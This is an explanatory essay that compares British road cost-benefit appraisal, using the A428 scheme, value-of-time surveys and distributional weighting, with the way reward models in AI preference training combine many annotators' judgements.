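# Lessons from public project appraisal for aggregating many people's preferences in AI

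## What public project appraisal does and how it resembles training AI on preferences

Cost-benefit analysis, or appraisal, is the official procedure for estimating a public project's benefits and harms to everyone it affects and comparing the total with the project's cost. Governments apply it to roads, railways and regulations. Analysts estimate each effect, convert as many as they can into money and add them up, so one person's shorter drive to work can offset another person's noisier garden. Companies that train AI systems on human judgements do something similar when they combine the preferences of many people who disagree into a single score that shapes how the system behaves. Economists have been refining and debating cost-benefit analysis for more than fifty years, while training AI on preferences is much newer.

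### One road, from minutes to pounds

West of Cambridge, between St Neots and Caxton Gibbet, the A428 narrows to a single carriageway. A 2016 review found that this stretch carried twice the traffic it was designed for. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's main roads, is building ten miles of dual carriageway to relieve it. Highways News reports in *Black Cat to Caxton Gibbet £1bn upgrade on track to be finished* that the scheme will cost £1 billion and open in spring 2027. The appraisal is in the Department for Transport's *A428 Black Cat to Caxton Gibbet Improvements Scheme Full Business Case* (July 2023 version).

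An appraisal begins with two forecasts, one with the scheme and one without it. Under the current guidance, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026), analysts count only the differences between the two. For the A428, the traffic model forecasts that a peak-time trip between the Renhold and Cambourne junctions in 2041 would take nearly 30 minutes without the new road and around 15 with it. To cover sixty years from opening, the analysts ran the model for 2026, 2041 and 2051, filled in the years between, and assumed that the savings would not grow further after 2051.

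Forecasts of this kind are often too optimistic. The latest *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*, by the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, covers 11 five-year evaluations of finished road schemes. Eight of them indicate that the scheme is not on track to deliver the value for money first expected. National Highways says this is because many schemes have saved less time than it forecast.

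Analysts then convert the time saved into pounds by multiplying the hours by a value of travel time, which is the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour of travel. At an illustrative £10 an hour, a driver who saves 15 minutes gains £2.50, and a thousand such drivers gain £2,500. The department's actual figures are national averages. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025) traces them to a national study of 2014/15, which relied mainly on surveys in which travellers chose between faster, more expensive trips and slower, cheaper ones.

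These values have a large effect on a scheme's estimated benefits. The International Transport Forum's *What is the Value of Saving Travel Time?* reports that when the United Kingdom replaced its 1994 values in 2015, the value for commuting rose by around 50%, the value for other non-work trips fell by around 25%, and the overall valuation fell by about 10%. A further 10% cut, with the traffic forecast unchanged, would reduce the benefits of the A428 scheme by about £63 million, more than twice the scheme's estimated benefit from preventing accidents.

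Analysts' last step before adding up is to discount each year's figure, counting a pound of benefit in a distant year as worth less than a pound now. The following totals for the A428 are in 2010 prices and discounted to 2010.

| Effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Journey time savings | 633.7 |
| Vehicle operating costs | −81.5 |
| Delays during construction | −39.2 |
| Greenhouse gases | −182.0 |
| Accidents | 28.6 |
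| Noise | 3.2 |
| Air quality | −0.1 |
| Indirect tax revenue | 44.8 |
| **Total benefits** | **407.5** |
| **Cost of building and upkeep** | **444.4** |

The £444.4 million here is lower than the £1 billion in the news mostly because it uses old prices and discounting. The accident line represents 689 fewer accidents and nine fewer deaths over sixty years. The greenhouse gas line represents an extra 2.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, mostly from traffic.

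The road's benefits fall £36.9 million short of its cost, a return of 92p for each pound. This first total includes only the effects for which the department regards the valuation method as tried and tested. The analysts then added £36.7 million for more reliable journeys and £282.3 million for wider economic effects, chiefly the higher productivity of firms that a faster road brings closer together. These additions raise the ratio of benefits to cost to 1.63, which the department classes as medium value for money. The guidance lists townscape, biodiversity and severance (a road cutting people off from places they want to reach) among the effects that analysts cannot yet feasibly price and should describe or score instead.

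Nobody can tell from the total who gains. In the calculations behind the 2022 version of the case, trips starting in St Neots bring benefits worth £1,886 per resident over the whole period, compared with £36 for trips starting in Peterborough and north-east Northamptonshire.

### What the value of an hour means

The theory behind the multiplication starts from utility, a number that measures how well off a person is by her own preferences. If a commuter would rather take a fast toll road than a slow free one, the toll road has the higher utility for her. Her willingness to pay for a change is the most money she would give up to get it. If she would pay up to £3 to skip a queue, her willingness to pay is £3.

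A traveller's marginal utility of time, written θ, is how much better off she is for one hour less of travel. It is higher on a packed train than in a quiet seat where she can work or sleep. The International Transport Forum finds that such uses of travel time can sometimes reduce the value of saving it to 20–25% below the conventional figure. Her marginal utility of income, written λ, is how much better off she is for one more pound. Economists usually assume that λ falls as income rises, so that an extra pound benefits a cleaner more than it benefits a surgeon.

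Suppose the commuter gives up v pounds to save an hour. She gains θ and loses λ × v. The most she would pay is the sum at which gain and loss cancel:

λ × v = θ, and therefore v = θ/λ.

This ratio is her value of travel time. With θ = 6 and λ = 0.5, it is £12 an hour. A richer traveller might mind the hour just as much (θ = 6) but care half as much about a pound (λ = 0.25), so his value would be £24 an hour. Early analysts instead priced travel time at average earnings, until work in the 1960s showed that an hour of leisure should be worth less than the wage.

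To say that two travellers mind the hour "exactly as much" is to make an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. Choices between time and money cannot supply that judgement, because they reveal only the ratio of θ to λ. If the commuter's θ and λ were both ten times larger, at 60 and 5, she would still pay £12 and make all the same choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises this as a difficulty for making humanity's combined preferences the target for AI, since the usual arguments for adding preferences up assume that utility is comparable across people.

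Given such comparisons, a social welfare function combines everyone's levels of wellbeing into one measure of how good an outcome is. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) recommends these functions as a tool for AI developers and describes two well-known ones. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weight. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes by the wellbeing of the worst-off person. Suppose one road would leave two people with wellbeing levels of 2 and 8, and another would leave them with 4 and 5. The utilitarian function ranks the first road higher (10 against 9), while the Rawlsian function ranks the second higher (4 against 2).

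### Training on human comparisons

Developers of language models cannot write down every behaviour they want, but people are fairly good at recognising a good answer. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on this ability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. Annotators, the people whose comparisons or ratings supply the training data, see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer uses their picks to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every response a score. A larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that an annotator would pick the higher-scoring response. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

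### When an AI system has to add people up

Many AI tasks don't require combining different people's preferences. An assistant that drafts one user's letters can follow that user's taste in tone, since often nobody else has much of a stake in it, though someone else would if the letter threatened a neighbour. *Aligned with Whom?* separates direct goals, which are those of whoever operates the system, from social goals, which take into account the other people it affects.

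Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that once a decision affects more than one person, somebody has to reconcile their preferences. Their test cases use real people's preferences about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, chatbot responses and trolley problems, which are thought experiments about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. Kidney allocation is the clearest example. A rule for ranking the waiting list might have to place a younger patient above or below one who has waited longer. People disagree about which patient should come first, and they cannot each have their own rule because each kidney can go to only one patient.

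A public chatbot falls between the letter and the kidney. Its developer could let users adjust it, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalisation among the alternatives to a single pooled reward model. But the chatbot still needs a default for matters such as how bluntly to discuss a frightening diagnosis. That default applies to every user who leaves the setting alone, including those who would have chosen the opposite.

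Annotators disagree about such defaults too. The standard fitting step treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared view of quality. This does little harm on a question of arithmetic. But on the diagnosis, two annotators may pick different responses because they want different things. Halpern and colleagues argue that the developer is then doing more than estimating a quantity. The fitted score now settles a conflict, even if no one meant it to.

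### The steps both sums share

The analysts of the A428 and the developers of a chatbot face the same series of decisions, starting with whose preferences to count. The road appraisal counts travellers across a wide area and people who live close enough to hear the traffic. But the analysts priced carbon at what it costs to cut emissions, so preferences about the climate do not enter directly. A reward model is trained on the preferences of whoever did the labelling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors produces a system that follows an implicit rule for combining those contractors' views, not the preferences of society.

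Project appraisal and AI preference training both use a statistical model to convert people's choices into numbers. Both also apply results from a small sample well beyond the people and situations sampled. Answers that travellers gave in 2014/15 help to value journeys on the A428 up to 2086. Annotators' choices have to generalise to responses that nobody compared, prompts that nobody tried and users who never labelled anything.

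The road appraisal uses the pound as its unit, or numéraire. A reward score has no such meaning outside the model, because only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. The two methods also use different data. The toll that someone will pay reflects how strongly she wants the faster road, although it also reflects what a pound is worth to her. A single choice between two responses shows which one the annotator preferred, but not how strongly.

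An appraiser can count every pound equally or apply distributional weights, which are multipliers that depend on a person's income. A reader of the appraisal can see which. Wojtowicz and colleagues write the corresponding sum for an AI system as

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_N u_N,

where u₁ is the utility that the first person gets from the system's behaviour, w₁ is the weight on that person, and so on for all N people. In standard reward training nobody enters the w's. The make-up of the data does the weighting: an annotator who labels twice as many pairs contributes twice as many terms to the fit. Under idealised conditions, Halpern and colleagues show, the result ranks responses in the same order as a voting rule known since the eighteenth century.

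The last decision is how to use the total. An appraisal goes to ministers, who consider the ratio of 1.63 alongside the unpriced effects and the government's plans for housing and growth around Cambridge. A reward score goes straight into training, which shifts the language model towards whatever scores higher. The developer chooses how strongly the scores affect the model. At a strong setting, even a small gap between two scores can move a large share of the model's answers from one response to the other.

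## Estimating what people want from the choices they make

A commuter's value of travel time is θ/λ, but nobody can observe θ or λ directly, so analysts have to infer the ratio from choices. In the 1960s they used real choices, mostly between ways of getting to work. By the early 1980s the British government wanted evidence on other kinds of trip too. Mackie, Wardman and colleagues (2003), in *Values of Travel Time Savings in the UK*, recount that it would have been difficult and expensive to find enough places where travellers had a real choice that would yield usable data. The researchers instead used stated-choice surveys, which ask respondents to choose between hypothetical trips. These surveys have been the norm ever since, although respondents don't have to pay for the faster trips they choose.

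### Inferring the value of an hour

Suppose a survey offers a driver two versions of the same journey, one of which takes 15 minutes less and costs £2 more, or £8 for each hour saved. If she picks the faster trip, she seems to value an hour at more than £8, and if she picks the slower one, at less. Repeating the question at other prices would narrow the range if her answers were perfectly consistent, but she might answer the same question differently a week later because she misread it or had just been late for work.

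The logit model allows for this. Write D for the advantage of the faster trip, which is what the driver gains in time minus what she loses in money:

D = θ × (hours saved) − λ × (extra pounds).

The probability that she picks the faster trip is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)).

When D is zero, she is equally likely to pick either trip, and as D grows, the probability that she picks the faster one rises towards 1. The number β is her choice precision, meaning how consistently her choices follow her preferences. For a driver with θ = 6 and λ = 0.5, whose value of time is £12 an hour, D is 6 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. If β is 1, she picks the faster trip 62% of the time, and if β is 4, she picks it 88% of the time. If β is close to zero, she picks each trip about half the time.

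The analyst knows the times, the costs and the answers. From these a computer finds the two coefficients, one on time and one on cost, that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The coefficients are not θ and λ themselves. Because β multiplies everything in D, they are βθ and βλ, and no amount of data of this kind will separate β from the rest. For the driver above they would be 6 and 0.5 if β were 1, or 24 and 2 if β were 4. But β cancels when the analyst divides one by the other:

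time coefficient / cost coefficient = βθ / βλ = θ/λ.

Both pairs give £12 an hour.

Some recent studies estimate the value of time directly. Börjesson, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2022), in *Can repeated surveys reveal the variation of the value of travel time*, use a model of this kind for Dutch travellers. If v is the traveller's value of an hour and b is the price at which the survey offers her one (£8 in the example), the model amounts to

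P = 1 / (1 + (b/v)^β).

Only the ratio of b to v matters in this model, so it assigns the same probability to half an hour for £4 as to a quarter of an hour for £2. In the simpler model, doubling both the time and the money makes the driver's choices more consistent. Real answers about long, expensive trips tend to be less consistent than the simpler model predicts, and the ratio model usually fits them better.

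### The British study of 2014/15

The Department for Transport's current values come from a national study that used a more elaborate version of this method. The engineering firm Arup ran the study with the Institute for Transport Studies in Leeds and Accent, a market research company. According to Dekker and colleagues, the team completed 8,623 interviews between October and December 2014, most of them online. It recruited 89% of respondents during a journey and the rest by telephone. The sample included 3,136 rail passengers, 3,025 car users, 1,043 bus passengers, and 1,419 users of trams, light rail and the London Underground.

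Each respondent made fifteen choices, in three sets of five, between options based on the trip they were making when recruited. The first set varied only time and cost. In the second, each option came with five typical journey times to show how unpredictable it was. The third added other features, such as heavy traffic for drivers and crowding for many public transport users.

The team then fitted eleven models, one for each combination of transport mode and trip purpose it covered. In these models, the value of time varies with the traveller's income, the length and cost of the trip, and other characteristics. To get national averages, the team applied the models to trips recorded in the National Travel Survey of 2010–12. It gave longer trips more weight, reasoning that a long trip is more likely to benefit from a new road or railway.

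The resulting values were £11.21 an hour for commuting, £5.12 for other trips outside work and £18.23 for travel on an employer's business. The business value was £8.31 for trips under 20 miles and £28.62 for trips of 100 miles or more.

The averaging step can change the estimate substantially. Tjiong, Dekker and colleagues (2022), in *The selection of income measures in value of travel time models*, reran the analysis for car users. The average value of travel time for commuters was £13.09 an hour in the survey sample and £11.70 in the nationally representative data. For other non-business trips, it fell by almost half, from £9.29 to £4.91. Some drop was expected because the surveyors had deliberately recruited extra long-distance travellers. The final figures are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±33% for commuting and ±70% for other non-business trips.

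### The same model in reward training

Now replace the two trips with two responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Machine-learning researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It is the binary logit model, with the difference in scores in place of βD. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states this equivalence and traces current methods of training on preferences to the economist Daniel McFadden's work on logit choice in the 1970s.

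The two models are also fitted in the same way. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider the case where a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Training the reward model is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The basic travel model is also a logistic regression on differences, but it has only two features, hours and pounds. A reward model built on the smallest version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 features, which are numbers the network computes from the text.

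The designers of a travel survey decide how far the options differ in time and in cost, and can vary one without the other. Two chatbot responses usually differ in many ways at once, which makes a reward model much harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, but we can't tell from this one choice whether she liked it because it was up to date or because it was cautious.

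### Where choice precision stops cancelling

The Bradley–Terry formula above has no β because the scores already include it, so the reward model estimates β times the strength of the annotator's preference. Suppose that, on some common scale of wellbeing, Ann prefers response A by 1 unit and chooses carefully, with a β of 2. Ben prefers it by 4 units but rushes through the task, with a β of 0.5. The product is 2 for both, so each picks A 88% of the time. Ben cares four times as much as Ann, but collecting more of their labels on this pair would not reveal the difference.

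A travel survey avoids this problem because it includes a price. If Ben rushed through one, his haste would weaken his responses to cost and time by the same factor, so the ratio would still give his true willingness to pay. It would not show whether he or Ann gains more wellbeing. Chatbot responses normally have no price, so there is no cost coefficient to divide by, but a developer could divide by another coefficient, such as the one for length. If annotators were willing to trade some accuracy for a shorter answer, β would cancel from the ratio of the accuracy and length coefficients, although the ratio would measure the value of accuracy in words saved instead of pounds.

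None of this affects how a single annotator ranks responses, because multiplying all her preferences by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. It becomes a problem when a developer combines different people's preferences, because careful annotators then appear to care more than hasty ones.

One common remedy is to give each annotator a separate β, which multiplies a score that all annotators share. Liu and colleagues describe several such models, including some in which β also depends on the type of prompt, since a person may be more reliable on some subjects than on others. The shared score lets the model estimate one annotator's β relative to another's, but it is a strong assumption. An annotator who knows exactly what she wants, but wants something different from most of the others, gets a low β and looks unreliable.

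### Losses, small savings and missing travellers

A price solves the problem of β, but travel surveys have other problems. One is that the answer depends on whether the question involves a gain or a loss. Börjesson and colleagues distinguish four types of choice, all of them relative to a trip that the respondent has actually made:

| Type of choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | The current trip, or a faster and more expensive one |
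| Willingness to accept | The current trip, or a slower and cheaper one |
| Equivalent gain | A faster trip at the current cost, or a cheaper one at the current speed |
| Equivalent loss | A slower trip at the current cost, or a more expensive one at the current speed |

For sums this small, standard economic theory predicts nearly the same value of time from all four kinds of choice. In practice, people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Willingness-to-pay choices therefore give a lower value of time, because the money is the loss and the time is the gain. Willingness-to-accept choices give a higher value because the time is the loss. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the two values, so £8 and £18 an hour would give √(8 × 18) = £12 an hour. This recovers the underlying value only if people overweight losses as much as they underweight gains.

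People also tend to value each minute less when the total saving is small. If the value of an hour is proportional to the size of the saving raised to the power 0.2, a five-minute saving is worth about 13% less per minute than a ten-minute saving. An official value therefore has to be based on an assumed size of saving, and the British team chose ten minutes. Dekker and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, though it matches earlier studies abroad.

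People who refuse surveys may also differ from those who answer. Someone in a hurry probably has a high value of time and is likely to refuse. Börjesson and colleagues compared national surveys that the Netherlands and Sweden had each repeated after more than a decade, and found that response rates had fallen in both countries. In Sweden in 1994, recruiters approached passengers on board buses and trains, where it was hard to avoid them, and more than 95% agreed to take part. By 2008, recruiters were working on platforms and at bus stops, and between 53% and 76% agreed. Among the Dutch travellers who agreed, the share who completed the survey fell from 59% to 48%.

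At a given income, most of the later surveys found lower values of time than the earlier ones. Travel may have become less of a burden now that passengers have phones and laptops, but Börjesson and colleagues think it more likely that values rose with incomes and the surveys missed the rise, partly because busy people had dropped out. Their best evidence is a 2007 survey of Swedish drivers that copied the 1994 questionnaire, locations, season and recruitment method, and deliberately repeated its mistakes. In that survey, the value of time had gone up. Using the same method could not prevent refusals, however, and completion among drivers fell from 65% to 55%.

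In 2009 the Dutch also tried a commercial internet panel and got implausibly low values. Many of the panel's members had plenty of spare time, and some used survey rewards to supplement their income. Adjusting the sample to match the population's demographics hardly helped, because the values were low in every group. In 2011 the Dutch went back to recruiting at stations, bus stops, petrol stations and car parks. Developers who recruit annotators online could easily have the same problem, because a pool that matches the public in age, sex and education can still leave out almost everyone who is too busy to label chatbot responses.

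### How the value of time rises with income

Richer travellers generally pay more to save an hour. Economists summarise this as an income elasticity, the percentage by which the value of time rises when income rises by 1%. Someone with twice the income values time twice as much if the elasticity is 1, and about 41% more if it is 0.5.

The income elasticity of the value of time equals η, the rate at which λ falls with income, only if θ is the same at every income. If richer people also mind losing an hour more, perhaps because they are busier, the elasticity is larger than η.

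The estimates vary widely. A 2016 meta-analysis of European studies by Wardman and colleagues, cited by Dekker and colleagues, put the elasticity at around 1.0. The department assumes the same figure when it raises its values in line with incomes. Surveys that compare richer and poorer people at a single point in time usually give lower estimates. Börjesson and colleagues found estimates from 0.07 to 0.9, with a consensus range of 0.3 to 0.5.

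The gap may arise partly because the two methods measure different things. A meta-analysis that covers many countries and decades also reflects whatever else changed as incomes grew, including working hours and the comfort of trains. But if λ falls as a country gets richer, its travellers should also become less sensitive to prices, and the evidence on that is mixed. Börjesson and colleagues cite a Toronto study in which the weight on cost fell as incomes rose, two studies that found no decline in price sensitivity over time, and another in which drivers in several Western countries became more sensitive to the price of fuel.

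Poor income data may explain more of the gap. Respondents dislike stating their income, so surveys ask them to tick a band, and many still decline to answer. About a fifth of respondents in the Swedish public transport samples gave no answer. The British survey had eight bands, and the analysts treated everyone in the top household band as having £130,000 a year. The survey also asked for income before tax, not the income people have available to spend.

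Tjiong and colleagues tested how much this last point matters. Using a separate survey of household spending, they converted each British car user's gross income into income after tax, and then into disposable income, which also includes social benefits. They did this for both household income and the respondent's personal income. The elasticities were as follows.

| Income measure | Commuting, household | Commuting, personal | Other non-business, household | Other non-business, personal |
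|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| After tax | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Disposable | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The elasticity rises down each column because taxes and benefits narrow the spread of incomes. On average, benefits added 112% to the gross income of households in the lowest band, while tax took 25% from those in the top band. Among the commuters, a household with 1% more gross income had about 0.74% more disposable income. The travellers' choices were the same as before, so the same spread in values of time now corresponded to a narrower spread of incomes. Dividing the gross figure of 0.58 by 0.74 gives 0.78, which matches the re-analysis. *Unit income elasticity of the value of travel time savings* had earlier argued that allowing for income tax, among other adjustments, could reconcile survey estimates of around 0.6 with the figure of 1 that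 governments used.

With disposable household income, neither British estimate differs from 1 by a statistically significant amount. All three versions of household income fit the commuters' answers almost equally well, so their choices can't be used to tell which version is right. The case for disposable income is that it comes closest to the budget people actually have. Switching to it barely changes the average value of time for car commuters, which goes from £11.70 to £11.79. Using personal instead of household income cuts the average to about £9, but it fits the answers less well.

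Richard Batley and Thijs Dekker raised a more basic objection in 2019, which Dekker and colleagues restate. In economic theory, a pound matters because of what else it can buy, and λ falls with income because a richer person has already bought the things she wants most. A survey that offers a choice between two trips has no question about what the respondent would do with the £2 she saves by taking the slower one, and it does not let her buy a little more or less of anything. Her answers therefore do not show whether each further pound is worth less to her than the one before. Batley and Dekker conclude that a model based only on such choices is consistent with the theory only if λ is constant, in which case the value of time does not change with income.

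Analysts still estimate income effects from these surveys, and the software allows it. Richer respondents do pick the faster trip more often, but the objection undermines the step from that pattern to a claim about λ. A surgeon and a cleaner who answer differently may differ in many ways besides income, and their answers don't show how the cleaner would choose after a large pay rise. According to Dekker and colleagues, the solution is to collect data on how much people spend and travel as well as on which option they pick. Researchers in Austria have tried this with 748 workers, who kept a diary of their trips, activities and spending for a week.

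## Adding up gains in money

Once analysts have priced each group's time savings, they have to add them up. In 1971 the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a convention for this, which Rizzi and Steimetz quote in *On Using Standard Values of Time in Project Appraisal*: gains should be "added without regard to the individuals to whom they accrue". Every pound then counts the same. Because a pound is probably worth more to some people than to others, this convention can give people unequal weight even though it sounds neutral.

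### The weights inside an unweighted total

Suppose a new road saves one traveller h₁ hours, another h₂ hours, and so on. Each traveller's wellbeing rises by θ × h. To get from these gains to the welfare of society, we need a social weight s for each person, which says how much a gain in her wellbeing counts. Then

change in welfare = s₁θ₁h₁ + s₂θ₂h₂ + …

The analyst who follows Harberger adds up hours multiplied by values of time. Since each value of time is θ/λ, this gives

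total in pounds = (θ₁/λ₁)h₁ + (θ₂/λ₂)h₂ + …

The two sums match term by term if s₁ = 1/λ₁, s₂ = 1/λ₂ and so on. An analyst who treats the total in pounds as a measure of welfare therefore gives each traveller a weight proportional to 1/λ. If λ falls as income rises, richer travellers get larger weights.

Tristán Gálvez and Sergio Jara-Díaz derived this result for travel time in 1998. In *The Value of Travel Time Savings in Evaluation*, Mackie, Jara-Diaz and Fowkes say that it reveals "highly regressive assumptions" behind the use of willingness to pay in appraisal. The result also holds outside transport. *Distribution effects*, a chapter by an official Norwegian committee on cost-benefit analysis, derives the same weights for a cleaner environment.

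Two imaginary towns show how much the weights can matter. Each has 1,000 commuters, who earn £60,000 in one town and £20,000 in the other. They all mind an hour of travel equally, so θ is the same for everyone. If λ is 1/income, which corresponds to an η of 1, a pound is worth three times as much to a commuter in the poorer town. With θ = 0.0002, the value of time is £12 an hour in the richer town and £4 in the poorer one. The government can afford only one of two roads, which cost the same.

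| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Town that benefits | Richer | Poorer |
| Hours saved per commuter | 20 | 40 |
| Total hours saved | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Value of an hour | £12 | £4 |
| **Total in pounds** | **£240,000** | **£160,000** |
| **Total gain in utility** | **4** | **8** |

An analyst who adds up pounds picks project A, although project B saves twice as many hours and brings twice the utility. Adding up pounds gives the richer commuters who benefit from A three times the weight of the poorer commuters who benefit from B, so A's total rises from 4 to 12 while B's stays at 8.

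The Department for Transport avoids this outcome for commuting by applying the same national average value to everyone, though this has its own problems. But the same thing can happen wherever analysts use market prices. *Distribution Incidence Research* (Batley, 2026), a report for the department, quotes an American example from Zachary Liscow and Cass Sunstein. An agency has $10 million for a levee that could protect either 50 homes worth $210,000 each in a richer community or 100 homes worth $90,000 each in a poorer one. The conventional method favours the 50 homes because they are worth $10.5 million in total, compared with $9 million for the 100 homes.

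Which project is better depends on why the richer commuters pay more to save an hour. Suppose instead that a pound is worth the same in both towns, but the richer commuters mind an hour of travel three times as much. They would still pay £12 an hour and the poorer commuters £4, but project A would now bring 50% more utility than project B, and the analyst who added up pounds would be right. An analyst can't tell from travellers' choices which case is true, because those choices depend only on the ratio of θ (how much a traveller minds an hour of travel) to λ (how much a pound is worth to them).

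*Should values of time be differentiated?* (Börjesson and Eliasson, 2017) finds that most of the variation in values of time that matters for practical appraisal comes from differences in θ. For example, some trips are less comfortable than others, and travellers who especially dislike long journeys tend to choose faster ways to travel. A high value of time is therefore not always a sign of a high income, although the 1/λ weights remain.

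### Counting in hours instead of pounds

An analyst could add up hours instead of money. Consider a road that saves the poorer town 40,000 hours and costs the richer town £200,000 in taxes. The poorer commuters value their hours at £160,000, so the road has a net loss of £40,000. To add up hours instead, the analyst has to convert the tax into hours. Each richer commuter pays £200 in tax and would pay £12 to save an hour, so the tax is as bad for her as losing 16.7 hours. The whole town's loss is about 16,700 hours, which leaves a net gain of about 23,300 hours. Changing the unit turns a net loss into a net gain, even though the road affects each person in the same way.

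The choice of unit can't turn one person's gain into a loss. A poorer commuter who gains £8 has gained the equivalent of two hours. But the conversion rate differs from person to person, so the choice of unit affects how large one person's gain looks beside another's loss. Brekke (1997), in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis*, gives the general rule that the less valuable a unit is to someone, the more units it takes to express her gain, and the more she counts in the total. Measuring in money therefore gives more weight to people who value money least, and measuring in hours gives more weight to people who mind losing an hour least. Measuring in hours doesn't skew the total in the two towns only because θ is the same for everyone there.

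Using a different unit can also change which of two projects ranks higher. Hammitt (2020) shows this with two health policies in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*. To put illustrative numbers on his example, suppose a poorer group would pay $50,000 for an extra year of life and a richer group would pay $200,000. One policy gives the poorer group 3,000 life years, and the other gives the richer group 1,000. Either policy costs each group $80 million.

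| | Net total in dollars | Net total in life years |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 life years for the poorer group | −$10 million | +1,000 |
| 1,000 life years for the richer group | +$40 million | −1,000 |

When gains are added up in dollars, only the second policy is worth having, but when they are added up in life years, only the first is. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) argue in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* that people generally offer more of whatever they already have plenty of. A total in money therefore tends to be unfair to the poor, and a total in life years tends to be unfair to people who can expect to die young.

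These reversals depend on limits to trade. If commuters could sell each other shorter journeys, those in the richer town would buy hours from those in the poorer town until everyone valued an hour at the market price. Everyone would then have the same conversion rate, so the result would be the same whichever unit was used. Hammitt traces the differences to markets that don't exist and to goods, such as health, that people can hardly trade.

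Brekke's article drew two replies. Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, argued that a properly conducted analysis gives the same result in any unit. Drèze (1998), in *Distribution matters in cost-benefit analysis*, accepted that unweighted totals can depend on the unit and saw this as another reason to abandon them, because he found no plausible alternative to distributional weights. The two positions are closer than they look, because a welfare calculation adjusts its weights to fit the unit, and Hammitt notes that Johansson considered an unweighted sum a very unusual way to understand cost-benefit analysis.

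To adjust the figures for the road that costs the richer town £200,000, the analyst can multiply each pound by the λ of the person who gains or loses it. The gains are then 8 units of utility and the losses 3.33, a net gain of 4.67. Multiplying each of the 23,333 hours by θ instead gives the same result. But no one can observe these multipliers, which Johansson called a formidable problem. Hammitt regards the choice of weights as a moral judgement that no measurement can settle.

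Someone who prefers unweighted totals can accept all of this and deny that the totals measure welfare. The economist Karine Nyborg writes that cost-benefit analysis measures total net willingness to pay, "neither more nor less". But then the analyst needs another reason to think that a project with a larger total is better.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins criticised his colleagues for basing recommendations on comparisons between different people's utility. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks responded with tests that seemed to make such comparisons unnecessary. A project passes Kaldor's test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give the project up. Neither test requires anyone to pay. Zerbe and Scott recount in *(Almost) Everybody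 Wins* that Kaldor saw the decision whether to compensate the losers as a political one.

Suppose a road saves the richer town 20,000 hours and costs the poorer town £200,000. The richer commuters would pay up to £240,000 for it, so it passes the test. If each of them pays £220 to a poorer commuter, who has lost £200, everyone comes out £20 ahead, and it would be hard to object. Without the payment, the richer town gains 4 units of utility and the poorer town loses 10, but the test still approves the road.

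In practice the losers hardly ever receive the payment. According to Zerbe and Scott, the cost of finding the losers, working out their losses and paying them would usually exceed the project's net gain. In transport projects, the winners are also hard to identify. If landlords in the richer town raise rents because the commute is shorter, the commuters may have little of the gain left to share. Batley reports that researchers tried to estimate how much of the benefit of British transport projects stays with travellers and how much passes into rents, wages and prices, but found no figures they considered good enough to use.

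Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941 that Kaldor's test can be inconsistent, because a change and its reversal can both pass. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that this can happen even when two people with identical preferences swap places. Suppose Ann earns £400 a week and has 40 free hours, Bob earns £1,000 and has 32, and each person's wellbeing is income multiplied by free hours. Ann is then at 16,000 and Bob is at 32,000. If a reform swaps their jobs, Ann could give up £500 a week and still be at 16,000, while Bob would need an extra £400 to get back to 32,000. Ann could compensate Bob with £100 a week to spare, so the reform passes. But if she doesn't compensate him, they have simply traded positions, and swapping the jobs back also passes by £100.

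The £100 depends on Ann actually compensating Bob. Without compensation, the two have only swapped positions. If she did pay him, he would have both the higher income and the longer free time, and a richer person will pay more for free time.

Under Hicks's test, both swaps fail by £100. Scitovsky proposed requiring a project to pass both tests, which would block the swap in either direction. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that this isn't enough when there are more than two options. They construct three situations in which moving from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first all pass both tests. To prevent such cycles, the weight given to each person has to change as people's circumstances change, rather than stay fixed.

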